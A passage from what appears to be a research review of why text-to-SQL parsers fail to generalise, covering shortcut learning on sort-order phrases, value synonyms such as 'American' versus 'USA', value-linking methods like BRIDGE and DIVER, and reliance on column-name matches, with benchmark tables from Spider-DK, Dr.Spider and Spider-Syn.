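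"From old to young" is a highly available cue because the words appear in the question. The column's type is available too, but it doesn't indicate the sort direction on its own when both phrases are equally common. To use it, the parser must combine a cue from the question with one from the schema and let each change the meaning of the other. Skewed data can make the phrase more available as well as more predictive. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation to the correct label.

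### Theory from 2026

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes an exclusive-or in an ordinary nonlinear network, which none of the older theory did. Each input is a long string of plus and minus ones. The correct answer is the exclusive-or of the first two entries, which four neurons can compute. The third entry is a shortcut that agrees with the correct answer in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples.

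They prove that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. If the exceptions are rare enough relative to the length of the input, the shortcut then suppresses the exclusive-or. After enough training to have learned the exclusive-or if there were no shortcut, the network is right on nearly all ordinary examples and wrong on nearly all exceptions. In a simulation with inputs of length 100 and 10% exceptions, the shortcut kept growing and the exclusive-or stayed suppressed.

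With more exceptions the outcome changed. The shortcut grew, overshot and shrank again, and some neurons picked up the exclusive-or. Other neurons kept the shortcut, so the network never entirely lost it. For an idealised single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate how fast the correct rule grows once the shortcut has settled:

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

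The rate is 0.40 with 10% exceptions, 0.09 with 1%, and 0.014 with 0.1%. Under this formula the correct rule always catches up eventually, but it grows nearly thirty times more slowly when exceptions are a hundred times rarer. If a parser's training stops at a fixed point, it may end before the correct rule catches up.

The proof and simulation differ from text-to-SQL in two ways that matter here. In the proof, the shortcut is a separate third input, whereas in text-to-SQL the phrase is itself one of the exclusive-or's two inputs. The simulated network also receives fresh examples at every step, so it cannot memorise its exceptions. A parser trained repeatedly on the same few exceptions can memorise them, after which they too stop providing a training signal.

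The number of exceptions matters as well as their share, according to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026). The paper treats learning as compression, where the total length is the length of the rule plus the length of whatever the rule fails to predict. A learner moves to a more complex rule only when the improvement in prediction saves more bits than the longer rule adds. In the invented example, which has 100 questions, the phrase rule leaves a loss of 32.5, or 47 bits. If the combined rule takes 200 more bits to write down, the learner keeps the phrase rule. With 1,000 questions in the same proportions, the combined rule saves 469 bits, so the learner switches to it. On this account, a larger dataset could fix the fault even if it were just as skewed. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks followed the predicted sequence of rules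 on a partly artificial benchmark.

There is even evidence that skew can help. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers, the type of network to which BERT and T5 belong, to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number. They varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in training and ran each set-up 30 times from different random starting weights. The table gives the share of runs that at some point answered every test question correctly when the shortcut was always wrong:

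| Shortcut right in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

The smaller network behaved as the older theory would suggest, and at 90% it never stopped relying on the shortcut. The larger one did best with the most skewed data. Chou and Hoang's explanation starts from the same fact as gradient starvation. Once the shortcut handles the ordinary examples, their gradients shrink, and most of the remaining gradient comes from the exceptions. In the invented example, too, each exception's gradient is nine times as large as an ordinary question's. A network with enough capacity may learn the true rule from this concentrated signal. Chou and Hoang observed the pattern in the gradients but did not intervene to test whether it causes the result.

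This success is weak evidence that a parser would do the same. At 90%, the transformers had about 1,600 exceptions to learn from and went through them up to 15,000 times. Spider has only 8,659 training questions across all subjects, so it must have far fewer that sort people by birth date. The success was also unstable under a stronger penalty on large weights, where 21 of the 30 runs found the true rule at 90% but 15 of those later fell back to the shortcut. Still, the experiment shows that a 90:10 skew does not always produce the wrong rule. The outcome also depends on the number of exceptions, the size of the network and the length of training, and nobody has reported these for the phrase "from old to young".

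### Changing the phrase, then changing the column

If parsers rely on the phrase and neglect the column, they should succeed when the phrase changes and fail when the column changes. In 2023, Chang and colleagues ran a set of 17 tests called Dr.Spider, which includes tests close to both of these. Three of the 17 change the database, nine change the wording of the question, and five change the SQL it calls for. The set contains about 15,000 pairs, each with one version from before a change and one from after it. Because the same parser answers both versions, any difference between the two scores comes from the change.

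The sort-order test reverses the direction. "From the oldest to the youngest" becomes "from the youngest to the oldest", the correct query changes from `DESC` to `ASC`, and the column stays the same. All the replacement phrases are common in Spider's training data. The equivalent-columns test leaves the question alone and stores the same information in another form, for instance as a birth year in place of an age. These are the execution accuracies before and after each change, in per cent:

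| Parser | Sort order: before | After | Equivalent columns: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAT-SQL + BERT | 72.9 | 68.2 | 79.8 | 12.0 |
| SmBoP | 75.5 | 76.6 | 81.2 | 37.2 |
| T5-3B | 74.5 | 73.4 | 78.3 | 36.4 |
| T5-3B with PICARD | 79.2 | 74.5 | 88.7 | 43.7 |
| Codex, prompted | 57.8 | 57.8 | 78.8 | 51.6 |

SmBoP is a parser that builds a query from its smallest parts up, and Codex is a version of GPT-3 trained on computer code. Reversing the phrase lowered PICARD's accuracy by 4.7 points, or nine questions out of 192. Replacing the column lowered it by 45 points, from about 339 correct answers out of 382 to about 167.

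So the parsers know both directions and can choose between them when a familiar phrase tells them which to use. The equivalent-columns result is harder to interpret, because the test mixes five kinds of change:

- splitting one text column into several, such as a name into first and last name
- turning a yes/no column into text
- turning a text column into a yes/no column
- turning one text column into several yes/no columns
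- replacing one number with another, such as an age with a birth year

Only the last of these involves anything like the age-order problem, and Chang and colleagues don't report a separate score for it. Many of the lost points must have other causes. In one example, PICARD had to select dogs using a new yes/no column called `is_dog`, and it wrote `is_dog = 'D'`.

PICARD got one of the two birth-year examples right. Asked for the type and weight of the youngest pet, it wrote `ORDER BY pet_birthyear DESC LIMIT 1`. An `age` column would have needed ascending order, so the parser reversed the direction to suit the column, which it could not have done if it always followed the phrase alone.

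The other question was about the songs of the youngest singer. PICARD wrote `ORDER BY age LIMIT 1`, although the singer's `age` column had become `birthyear` and the question never mentions age. This error differs from the one in Spider-DK, where the parser found the right column but sorted it in the wrong direction. Here, PICARD seems to have produced a ready-made clause for "youngest", including the column name, but one example can't show how common that is.

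Some research on the internals of text-to-SQL models suggests something similar. In *TinySQL*, Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 33 million to 1 billion weights on artificial questions and tracked which output was most probable at each successive layer. SQL keywords became probable in earlier layers than table names did. A model that chooses its keywords before it has worked out the schema would be prone to ignore the column. But in their data the phrase alone always determined the direction, so there were no exceptions like the birth date.

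Codex is the hardest case to explain by Spider's frequencies. It was only prompted, not fine-tuned on Spider, yet it still lost 27 points when the columns changed. Part of the difficulty must therefore lie in the task itself or in habits learned from other data. For example, "oldest" is similar to "highest", "largest" and "most", which all usually mean descending order, and a model could learn that from almost any collection of code. But Codex lost far fewer points than the four parsers trained on Spider, even though it started at about the same level as three of them. We would expect this if Spider's skew made things worse, but Codex is also a much larger model with much broader training, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

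### Why rare pairings are hard to avoid

Spider's authors could have added more birth-date questions if they had known about this problem. The trouble is that there are a great many such pairings, and most are probably rare. Li, Mimno and Jo (2026), in *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, reduced 20,489 queries to templates by replacing every table name, column name and value with a placeholder. More than half of the queries came from Spider. They found 4,587 templates, with very uneven use:

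| Share of all queries | Templates needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7 |
| 50% | 140 |
| 70% | 605 |
| 90% | 2,565 |
| 100% | 4,587 |

The last tenth of the queries, about 2,050, use 2,022 templates, so nearly every one of those templates occurs just once. The distribution resembles a power law, in which frequency falls by a fixed proportion each time the rank doubles, although a statistical test rejected an exact power law. On the line that Li and colleagues fitted, the tenth most common template is about an eighth as frequent as the most common one. The long tail is partly due to style, since queries with the same meaning can have different templates.

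These templates are much coarser than the pairings that matter for "from old to young". `ORDER BY age DESC` and `ORDER BY birth_date DESC` have the same template because the placeholder hides the column, and the template doesn't include the wording of the question. Each template divides further into combinations of phrase and column type. Nobody has counted these, but a combination can't be more common than its template, so if a template occurs once, each combination under it occurs at most once.

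A larger dataset collected in the same way would have much the same proportions. Common pairings would gain the most examples, and a pairing that made up 10% of its kind would still make up about 10%. That pairing would have more examples than before, which on Kasetty and colleagues' account could eventually be enough for a network to learn the correct rule. But the larger dataset would also include new pairings that occur only once, and a single example is very easy to memorise.

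## Why does a parser that handles "USA" miss "American" or "United States"?

People have many words for something that a database stores in only one way. A parser may have learned from a training question that "in the US" means `billing_country = 'USA'`, but the next user may write "American", "United States" or "the States". Gan and colleagues put questions of this kind in type T3. One of them is "List all American airline names and their abbreviations", which needs this query:

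```sql
SELECT airline, abbreviation
FROM airlines
WHERE country = 'USA'
```

RAT-SQL + GAP left out the last line, so its query lists every airline in the table. Spider's development set has an equivalent question with the words "for airlines in the USA", which include the value "USA" exactly as the table stores it.

Getting from "American" to the missing line takes three steps, and a parser can fail at any of them:

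1. noticing that the word calls for a condition
2. choosing the column, `country`
3. writing the value as the database stores it, 'USA'

If the parser leaves out the condition on country, the user gets a list that is too long but looks reasonable. If it writes `country = 'American'`, the list is empty, which at least suggests that something went wrong.

Exact match ignores values, so it can detect the first two mistakes but not the third. Execution accuracy normally detects all three but doesn't show which one occurred.

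A parser can learn from other databases that a nationality in a question means filtering rows on a country column, but not whether this database stores 'USA', 'US' or 'United States'. So a parser that writes the wrong value may never have had the information it needed. A missing filter is closer to what Gan and colleagues were looking for, which was a failure to apply knowledge that the training questions demonstrate.

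### Matching by spelling

Most parsers of the time found values by comparing spellings. *Bridging Textual and Tabular Data for Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing* (Lin, Socher and Xiong, 2020) describes the method in detail for the parser BRIDGE.

Before the neural network runs, ordinary software collects the distinct values in each column. It converts them and the question to lower case, then looks for the longest stretch of characters that a value and the question share. In "how many students keep cats as pets?" it finds the value 'cat'. The shared stretch must start and end within two characters of a word boundary, so 'cat' doesn't match "category". Two thresholds then remove weak matches. The software ignores numbers, because a number in a question is often a limit that isn't in the database.

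BRIDGE adds up to two matched values per column to the network's input, after the column's name, with a special marker in front. If the user writes "airlines in the USA", the input contains the column name `country`, the marker and 'USA'. The marker's position shows which column the condition belongs to, and the added text shows how the database spells the value. Scholak and colleagues use the same kind of input for PICARD.

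"American" and 'USA' share only the letter "a", so the software finds no match in the `country` column. Even "French" and 'France' share at most two letters in a row. If an airline table also includes the carrier American Airlines, the match would point to the wrong column. Lin and colleagues knew about this limitation and left cases such as "LA" for 'Los Angeles' to future work.

BRIDGE can also build a query only from SQL keywords, digits, table and column names, and words copied from the question, so it cannot write 'USA' unless the question contains it. Even if it correctly filtered on the `country` column, it would have to write something like `country = 'American'`. Lin and colleagues expected that copying the matched database text instead would improve execution accuracy.

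### Why spelling was enough for Spider

On Spider's development questions, this simple method found 92.2% of the text values that the reference queries use, and 90.0% of the values it found were in the reference query. These high rates are unsurprising, since the students who wrote the questions could see the tables' contents. *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution* (2021) points out that synonyms for stored values do occur in Spider, but with a recall of 92.2% there can't be many.

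This allows another shortcut, in which a parser adds a text condition whenever the software finds a match and omits it otherwise. The parser would rarely be wrong on the development questions, since about 31% of them need a text value and the software finds a match in 30.9% of all development questions. For "American airline names", this rule produces the query that RAT-SQL + GAP wrote.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the parser had learned the rule. It can't have followed the rule every time, because it got about 39 of the 73 T3 questions right. Matching also worked less well on the training questions than on the development questions. It found only 74.9% of the training values, partly because some training databases came without their contents, so a parser did see conditions in training whose values had not been matched.

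Lin and colleagues also tested BRIDGE with parts of the method removed. Without any matching, its average exact match on Spider fell by 1.6 points. When they kept the marker but removed the text of the value, the score didn't fall. The value's spelling could help this score only indirectly, and the parser apparently needed only the marker to show which column to use. On WikiSQL, where 76.8% of the development queries contain a text value, execution accuracy fell from 91.7% to 88.5% without matching.

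### What ConceptNet added

The exact-match scores on T3, which range from 2.7% for GNN to 53.4% for RAT-SQL + GAP, measure whether a parser noticed the condition, chose the right column and got the rest of the query right, apart from values. Some of the parsers didn't have to write values at all. RAT-SQL as published leaves them out of its queries, as Lin and colleagues note, and the simplified language that IRNet generates cannot represent them.

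IRNet answered about 31 of the 73 T3 questions correctly (42.4%), compared with 19 for plain RAT-SQL, even though it scored lower than plain RAT-SQL on the original questions. Gan and colleagues attribute this to IRNet's use of ConceptNet, a database of everyday word relations.

Guo, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Complex Text-to-SQL in Cross-Domain Database with Intermediate Representation*, designed IRNet for databases whose contents the parser cannot read. Because IRNet cannot compare the question with stored values, it looks up a value from the question in ConceptNet and collects the entries under "is a type of" and "related terms". If an entry matches all or part of a column name, IRNet flags that column. For example, if ConceptNet lists France as a type of country, IRNet can use a question about France to flag `country` or `billing_country`.

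The ConceptNet lookup helps the parser choose the column, and probably helps it notice that a condition is needed. It doesn't help with the value, because it checks only column names, not the spellings stored in the table. It also depends on how the column is named, so a column of countries called `origin` gets a flag only if ConceptNet relates `origin` to the word in the question.

Guo and colleagues say that IRNet treats a phrase as a value only if it is in single quotation marks, which people don't normally put around a word like "American". But Gan and colleagues say that IRNet uses ConceptNet to recognise countries, states and cities, so the version they ran presumably looked up unquoted words as well. They didn't test IRNet without ConceptNet, so their results don't show how much ConceptNet contributed.

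However much ConceptNet helps here, it covers only a narrow range of domain knowledge. IRNet scored below 5% on both T2 and T4, and Gan and colleagues say that ConceptNet doesn't generalise to other kinds of domain knowledge. As a general database of word relations, it also contains nothing about the codes that a company or a school district invents for its own use.

### Changing only the spelling of the value

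Dr.Spider, the set of 17 before-and-after tests, includes one for value synonyms. In its 506 questions, Chang and colleagues changed the words for a value and left the correct query as it was. "USA" becomes "US", for example, and "10 flights" becomes "ten flights". The number words make it a little broader than T3. Because the team published both scores, it is possible to separate wrong values from other mistakes. All figures are percentages:

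| Parser | Execution: before | After | Exact match: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAT-SQL + BERT | 62.3 | 18.6 | 60.3 | 38.1 |
| SmBoP | 68.6 | 29.1 | 67.4 | 40.7 |
| T5-3B | 64.0 | 35.8 | 62.1 | 43.7 |
| T5-3B with value linking | 68.6 | 46.4 | 67.8 | 47.0 |
| T5-3B with PICARD | 72.5 | 53.0 | 70.4 | 58.3 |

After the change, RAT-SQL + BERT wrote the right clauses for about 193 of the 506 questions, as measured by exact match, but got the right result for only 94. So at least 99 queries, about half of those counted as correct under exact match, had the condition on the right column but returned the wrong rows. Exact match doesn't check values or a few other details, but the two scores were almost equal before the change, so nearly all of these errors must come from wrong values.

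The parser also lost 22 points on exact match, and some of that loss must come from missing conditions and wrong columns, as in the airline query. Both kinds of failure are therefore common, but the T3 scores include only one.

As a control, another of the 17 tests replaces a value with a different one from the same column, spelled as it is in the database. For example, "singers from France" becomes "singers from Netherlands". PICARD's execution accuracy rose from 64.7% to 65.1%, and RAT-SQL + BERT's fell from 57.5% to 51.2%. Parsers have little trouble with an unfamiliar value if the user spells it as the database does.

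*Measuring Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing Model on the Question Generalizability* (2023) makes much the same comparison with a dataset called SPIDER-QG. One part of the dataset replaces the values in Spider's test questions with others from the same column, and another replaces them with synonyms. A third part rewords whole questions by back-translation (translating them into another language and back). Parsers of the time also did poorly on this dataset.

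### When value linking helps

The two T5-3B rows in the table differ only in whether the input includes matched database values. After the change, execution accuracy was 46.4% with matched values and 35.8% without them. The version with matched values was already more accurate before the change, so Chang and colleagues also looked only at the questions each version had originally answered correctly. The version with matched values still answered 63.7% of its questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the version without them.

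According to Chang and colleagues, matching by spelling helps with synonyms because the matched text shows the parser how the database writes the value. This only works when the synonym is spelled enough like the value to match, which is often true, as with "US" and "USA". "American" would not match, so linking would add nothing to the parser's input.

Exact match slightly reverses the result, with 67.2% of the originally correct answers remaining correct without linking and 66.2% with it. Chang and colleagues suspect that the parser came to rely on matches to choose columns, and so chose worse when a match disappeared.

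That is the same shortcut as before, and it is plausible, but one percentage point is only about three questions here. The version with linking still had the higher exact match after the change, 47.0% against 43.7%. The test clearly shows that linking helps the parser write the value, but it is very weak evidence that linking makes the parser worse at choosing the column.

Linking can improve that choice when the spelling matches. Another test removes the words that name the column, so that "do not own cats as pets" becomes "don't own cats". The parser then has to infer from "cats" alone that the condition concerns the type of pet. Of the questions it had answered correctly before this change, the parser still answered 68.7% correctly without linking and 78.1% with linking.

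### What pretraining on text supplies

A model trained on a large part of the web has processed "American", "USA" and "United States" in similar sentences many thousands of times, so it shouldn't need examples from Spider to learn that they are related.

The T3 scores support this. GNN learned its word representations from scratch and scored 2.7%. Plain RAT-SQL started from GloVe, a set of word vectors pretrained on a large collection of text, and scored 26.0%. RAT-SQL scored 41.1% with BERT and 53.4% with GAP. GNN differs from RAT-SQL in other ways too, but the three versions of RAT-SQL are reasonably comparable.

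T3 also improved the most, gaining 27 points from plain RAT-SQL to RAT-SQL + GAP, while none of the other four types gained more than about six. This makes sense if pretraining mostly supplies facts about words. Knowing that "American" and "USA" go together solves much of a T3 question, whereas the age-order questions need a rule that combines a phrase with a column.

Later language models were trained on far more text. Codex, which Chang and colleagues prompted without fine-tuning, scored 72.1% on the value-synonym questions before the change and 59.9% after it. It kept 78.6% of its originally correct answers, compared with 69.2% for PICARD. Part of this advantage may come from its prompt, which included three sample rows from each table and so sometimes showed how the value was written in the database.

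Still, Codex lost 12 points, and more training text would not necessarily have prevented that, because web text contains many spellings of a value while the database stores only one. According to *DeepEye-SQL* (2025), language models often write `country = 'USA'` when the database stores 'United States'. This is the reverse of the 2021 problem, since the model interprets the question correctly and puts the condition on the right column, but uses the most common spelling instead of the stored one.

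Codes are harder still. *DIVER* (Nan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database of Californian schools that stores "state special school" as 'SSS'. A model can't know this from its training unless it has seen the same database. A person could work it out quickly from the column and its description, but without them would have no more chance than the model.

### Looking values up

Newer systems therefore put more effort into finding the stored value. DeepEye-SQL searches by meaning instead of spelling. Before it receives a question, it converts the distinct values of each text column into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It then retrieves the values closest in meaning to the question and gives them to the language model. "American" and 'USA' share hardly any letters, but their embeddings should be close.

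However, a parser can't match "state special school" to 'SSS' by similarity of meaning, because the code has hardly any meaning of its own. Matching by similarity can also produce the wrong kind of condition. Nan and colleagues point out that a system that retrieves one similar value tends to require an exact match with it, even when the question calls for every value that begins the same way.

DIVER has a language model, GPT-4o, search the database before any SQL is written. It first splits the question into short clauses. For each clause, the model makes a guess, such as which column the words refer to, and picks one of eight tools to check it. One tool tests whether a column contains a given value, another returns the five most similar values, a third lists up to 20 distinct values in a column, and a fourth retrieves the column's description. The model reads the result, revises its guess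 and tries again, for up to five rounds. DIVER then summarises the findings in plain language and passes them to whichever model writes the query.

Nan and colleagues tested DIVER mainly on BIRD, a dataset whose databases average about 549,000 rows, compared with 2,000 in Spider. BIRD includes expert-written hints, many of which link phrases in the question to database values for the model. For example, "offers a magnet program" means `Magnet = 1`. Without the hints, the models that Nan and colleagues examined lost more than ten points of execution accuracy. DIVER is meant to replace these hints.

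On BIRD without hints, DIVER raised GPT-4o's execution accuracy from 32.1% to 43.0%. The team also tried it with CodeS, a family of language models specialised in SQL. The table gives execution accuracy in per cent, without and then with DIVER. The team used versions fine-tuned on BIRD for the first column of results and versions fine-tuned on Spider for the other two:

| Model | BIRD, no hints | Spider-DK | Dr.Spider value synonyms |
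|---|---|---|---|
| CodeS-1B | 38.5 → 43.5 | 64.7 → 69.0 | 59.7 → 66.2 |
| CodeS-3B | 43.4 → 46.8 | 71.8 → 76.1 | 67.0 → 66.8 |
| CodeS-7B | 45.2 → 49.5 | 72.0 → 76.6 | 72.7 → 71.2 |
| CodeS-15B | 47.9 → 50.9 | 70.7 → 74.8 | 71.9 → 72.5 |

DIVER adds three to five points on BIRD and more than four on Spider-DK. But in the test that isolates value synonyms, only the smallest model improves much, and the 3B and 7B models do slightly worse. Without DIVER, the larger models already score about 67% to 73% after values are replaced with synonyms, well above PICARD's 53.0%. CodeS's own value search still relies on overlapping words and characters, so the larger models' advantage over PICARD is more likely to come from what they learned in training than from better matching, although the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

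I suspect that the gains on Spider-DK come mostly from T4 questions, where a parser has to know that `decision` holds only "yes" and "no". Nan and colleagues don't break the gains down by type, but DIVER also raised CodeS-7B from 46.9% to 58.4% on another Dr.Spider test, in which the database stores the same information in a different form, such as yes/no columns. Seeing what a column contains helps a model in such cases, and it would help with T4 questions too. Most of the Spider-DK gain could instead have come from T3, but the value-synonym scores make that unlikely.

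On BIRD, DIVER improved value linking less than the overall scores suggest. Nan and colleagues compared the values in the predicted and reference queries using F1, which combines the share of predicted values that are right with the share of right values that the model found. CodeS-3B scored 79.5 with DIVER and 79.2 with its own value search. The difference was larger on questions that BIRD labels as challenging, at 72.9 against 67.6. In a sample of 154 questions, DIVER reduced the share with a wrong value in a condition from 14.4% to 11.1%, or by about five questions.

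Simply showing the model more of the database doesn't work either. Adding up to 20 distinct values per column to CodeS's ordinary input lowered its F1 from 79.2 to 78.1 for values and from 85.5 to 78.2 for tables and columns. Most of the added values were irrelevant to the question. The longer summaries from DIVER's search also lowered CodeS-15B's execution accuracy from 84.9% to 83.8% on Spider's ordinary development questions, where the user's words usually match the stored values already.

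## Why do parsers rely on words that match column names?

Parsers rely on matching words because Spider's questions often repeat column names, so picking the column named in the question is usually right in training. This fails when a user says "nation" and the column is `country`. It can also cause errors when a column's name contains a word that usually calls for an SQL function, such as "max" in `max_speed`.

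### Why the words match in Spider

The students who wrote Spider's questions could see the schema, and the rules they followed pushed them further towards its wording. Yu and colleagues ruled out vague questions, such as one asking for the most popular class at a university, because "popular" could refer to ratings or enrolment. They preferred asking for the class that the most students are taking, which points to the column `student_enrollment`. Each question also had to state exactly what information to return.

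Deng, Awadallah and colleagues (2020), in *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL*, found that in 39.2% of Spider's development questions, the user names every column that the query compares with a value. (Suhr and colleagues' figure of 72.4% also counts questions with no such comparison.) In eight older datasets, the share is between zero and 11.4%. *KaggleDBQA* (2021) calls Spider's wording unrealistic for this reason and introduces a dataset whose question writers did not see the original column names. Its databases come from Kaggle, a data-science website, and keep their abbreviated and obscure names.

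Parser designers also used the correlation between question words and column names. RAT-SQL flags words in the question that match names in the database. These flags gave it a strong cue for most questions, so training did little to make it learn others.

### One word used twice

Gan and colleagues warn that in type T5 of Spider-DK (unrelated to the language model T5), a parser may turn "max speed" into `MAX(max_speed)`. The database would reject this in a `WHERE` clause. After `SELECT` it would run, but a user who wanted the maximum speed of every aircraft would get only the highest value in the table.

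The mistake is possible because most parsers of the time chose the structure of a query before they filled in the names. For the aircraft question, the two steps would go like this:

1. The parser chooses a structure. "Max" usually calls for the function, so it writes `SELECT MAX(…)`.
2. The parser fills the gap. "Max speed" matches a column, so it writes `SELECT MAX(max_speed)`.

A person would see that "max" is part of the column's name, not an instruction. A top-down parser such as RAT-SQL decides on the function before it chooses a column, and it normally can't go back and remove the function once it reaches the column. SmBoP starts from the columns and values, so it might make this mistake less often, but it was not among the five parsers that Gan and colleagues tested.

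RAT-SQL + GAP got about 14 of the 33 T5 questions right. Gan and colleagues don't report how many of the other 19 it got wrong because it used a word twice.

Their one published T5 error is also open to dispute. The question is "Show average attendance for all stadiums", and the table has a column called `average`. The reference query lists that column:

```sql
SELECT average
FROM stadium
```

A parser that used "average" as both the function and the column name would write `SELECT AVG(average) FROM stadium`, which returns one number for all stadiums combined. That is a natural reading of the English. Spider also has a question asking for the average age "for all French singers", and its reference query does use `AVG(age)`. The wording "for each stadium" would have made the question unambiguous.

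There is still a good argument for the reference query. Suppose one stadium held ten matches with an average attendance of 1,000 and another held two with an average of 4,000. `AVG(average)` returns 2,500, but the average attendance per match was 1,500. An analyst who noticed that the column already holds averages would probably list them or ask the user which figure they wanted. The question tests whether a parser takes the column's contents into account, but failing it is not clear evidence that the parser misinterpreted the request.

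### How much of the structure comes from the question alone

In *Exploring Schema Generalizability of Text-to-SQL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much a query's structure depends on the schema. They trained one model to predict the parts of the query, such as its keywords, functions and nested queries, from the question alone, and a second model to predict them from the question and the schema. The first model predicted every part correctly for 86.1% of Spider's development questions, and the second for 87.3%. Across 11 combinations of training and test data, the averages were 79.3% and 80.1%.

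A parser trained on such data has little reason to consult the schema when it chooses a structure. Yet the schema can change the correct structure completely. "How many singers are there?" has at least three correct translations, depending on where the database keeps its singers:

| Where the singers are | Correct query |
|---|---|
| A table of singers | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM singer` |
| A column in a table of songs | `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT singer) FROM song` |
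| A value in a table of people | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM people WHERE identity = 'singer'` |

Li and colleagues wrote software that reorganises Spider's databases this way and updates the reference queries, but leaves the questions unchanged. RAT-SQL's exact match on the development questions fell only slightly, from 69.8% to 67.7%, when the reorganisation did not affect the correct query. It fell to 44.7% when the correct query changed. Even on questions the parser had trained on, its score fell from 98.2% to 60.8%.

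These training questions are strong evidence that the parser had tied a wording to a query structure, because the wording was familiar and only the database had changed. The software rewrote about one query in ten incorrectly, so that it returned a different result from the original. But about a third of the questions in the altered sets had no suitable variant and stayed as they were, which makes the drop look smaller than it is.

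### Replacing the matching words

If parsers choose a query's structure from the question's wording and its columns by their names, then replacing only the words that match those names should cause more errors in columns but not in SQL keywords. *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution* introduced Spider-Syn, a dataset that can test this. Four graduate students replaced the words for tables and columns in Spider's questions with common synonyms, such as "nation" for "country" or "number of residents" for "population". They chose synonyms to suit each database's subject, so "flight code" could replace "flight number" although "code" and "number" are not usually synonyms. The correct queries stayed the same, and native English speakers checked the substitutions.

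The students changed 873 of the 1,034 development questions. They left "id", "age", "name" and "year" alone as the standard words for what they describe. The table gives exact match in per cent for parsers trained on ordinary Spider questions:

| Parser | Spider | Spider-Syn | Spider-Syn, with the match restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | 48.5 | 23.6 | 38.2 |
| IRNet | 53.2 | 28.4 | 39.3 |
| RAT-SQL | 62.7 | 33.6 | – |
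| RAT-SQL + BERT | 69.7 | 48.2 | 62.6 |

For the last column, the team gave the software a list of synonyms for each table and column. If the user wrote "nation", the software renamed `country` to "nation" in the parser's input. The parser's weights did not change. This recovered about two thirds of what RAT-SQL + BERT had lost, so most of its loss came from the missing match rather than from some other effect of the new wording. The list contained the same synonyms that the students had used, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work with real users.

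As expected, RAT-SQL + BERT also got much worse at writing the `SELECT` clause, which needs column names, but only slightly worse at choosing the right keywords. Its `SELECT` score fell from 0.910 to 0.699 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while its keyword score fell from 0.897 to 0.876.

Part of the drop may come from substitutions that made the questions harder for people too. For example, "Which courses are taught on days MTW?" became "Which curriculum are taught on days MTW?", and "dog" became "puppy" in a database that records only dogs and cats.

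### Leaving the column out

People often don't mention a column. Someone who asks for singers "from the oldest to the youngest" needn't add "by age". Deng and colleagues built Spider-Realistic from 508 development questions whose queries compare a column with a value or use a column for an operation such as sorting. The first author removed or reworded the column names by hand, except those of the columns to return. For example, the stadium "with the highest capacity" became the one "that can accommodate the most people". The share of questions that name every compared column fell to 1.8%.

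RAT-SQL + BERT had an execution accuracy of 72.3% on all of Spider's development questions and 62.1% on Spider-Realistic. The 508 questions in Spider-Realistic come from a more complex part of the development set, so their complexity, as well as the missing column names, could contribute to the ten-point gap.

Comparing results within each set is more informative. Deng and colleagues also ran the parser without matching the question against stored values. Its score fell by 2.5 points on the ordinary questions but by 9.7 points on Spider-Realistic, where it scored 52.4%. When the user doesn't name the column, a matching value can still lead the parser to it, as "France" leads to `country`. So the parser could use evidence other than column names, but that evidence was also a match in spelling.

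In one of their examples, the parser was asked for the names of tournaments with more than ten matches and returned the first names of players. It apparently missed the right column, `tourney_name`, because the abbreviation didn't match the word "tournaments" in the question.

### Changing the name or changing the question

A match disappears whether the user chooses another word or the database designer does. Dr.Spider, the set of before-and-after tests, covers both cases, and Chang and colleagues included a control. In the control, the question is reworded but keeps the words that point to columns, values and SQL keywords. The table gives execution accuracy in per cent before and after each change:

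| Change | Questions | RAT-SQL + BERT | PICARD | Codex, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the column's name | 2,619 | 65.7 → 45.4 | 73.0 → 56.5 | 68.9 → 62.0 |
| Abbreviation in the column's name | 2,853 | 67.0 → 44.2 | 74.9 → 64.7 | 70.2 → 68.6 |
| Synonym in the question | 563 | 63.8 → 42.6 | 71.0 → 57.2 | 68.4 → 54.7 |
| Column only implied by the question | 579 | 79.8 → 58.0 | 86.9 → 64.9 | 80.8 → 51.1 |
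| Rewording that keeps the cues (control) | 2,819 | 74.5 → 67.2 | 79.6 → 78.3 | 76.6 → 69.7 |

PICARD lost only 1.3 points in the control, compared with 13.8 when the question used a synonym for the column and 16.5 when the column's name changed. Unfamiliar phrasing alone can't explain the two larger losses. Spider-DK has no such control, so these results are better evidence on whether the missing words cause the errors.

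The largest drops come from questions that only imply a column, such as "Which teachers are aged either 32 or 33?" instead of "Show the name of teachers aged either 32 or 33?" Codex lost almost 30 points on these questions. Chang and colleagues suspect that it was better adapted to the style of code comments than to the style of speech. The scoring may also contribute, because the reworded question doesn't specify whether to return names or ID numbers, and a query that returned ID numbers would get no credit.

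Abbreviated names such as `rank_pts` for `ranking_points` hardly affected Codex, which had trained on code from GitHub, where such names are common, but they lowered PICARD's score by 10.2 points. Spider's schemas spell out abbreviations, so a parser fine-tuned on Spider had little chance to learn them from it.

### Three youngest winners, or eight

Dr.Spider also has an example from a tennis database in which only a number changes. PICARD correctly handled a question about the "3 youngest winners", which calls for sorting by age and keeping three rows. When the number became 8, PICARD's query selected winners whose age is 8. The number had the wrong role, as "max" does in type T5. "Youngest" points to the column `winner_age`, and a number next to that word could be a value in the column.

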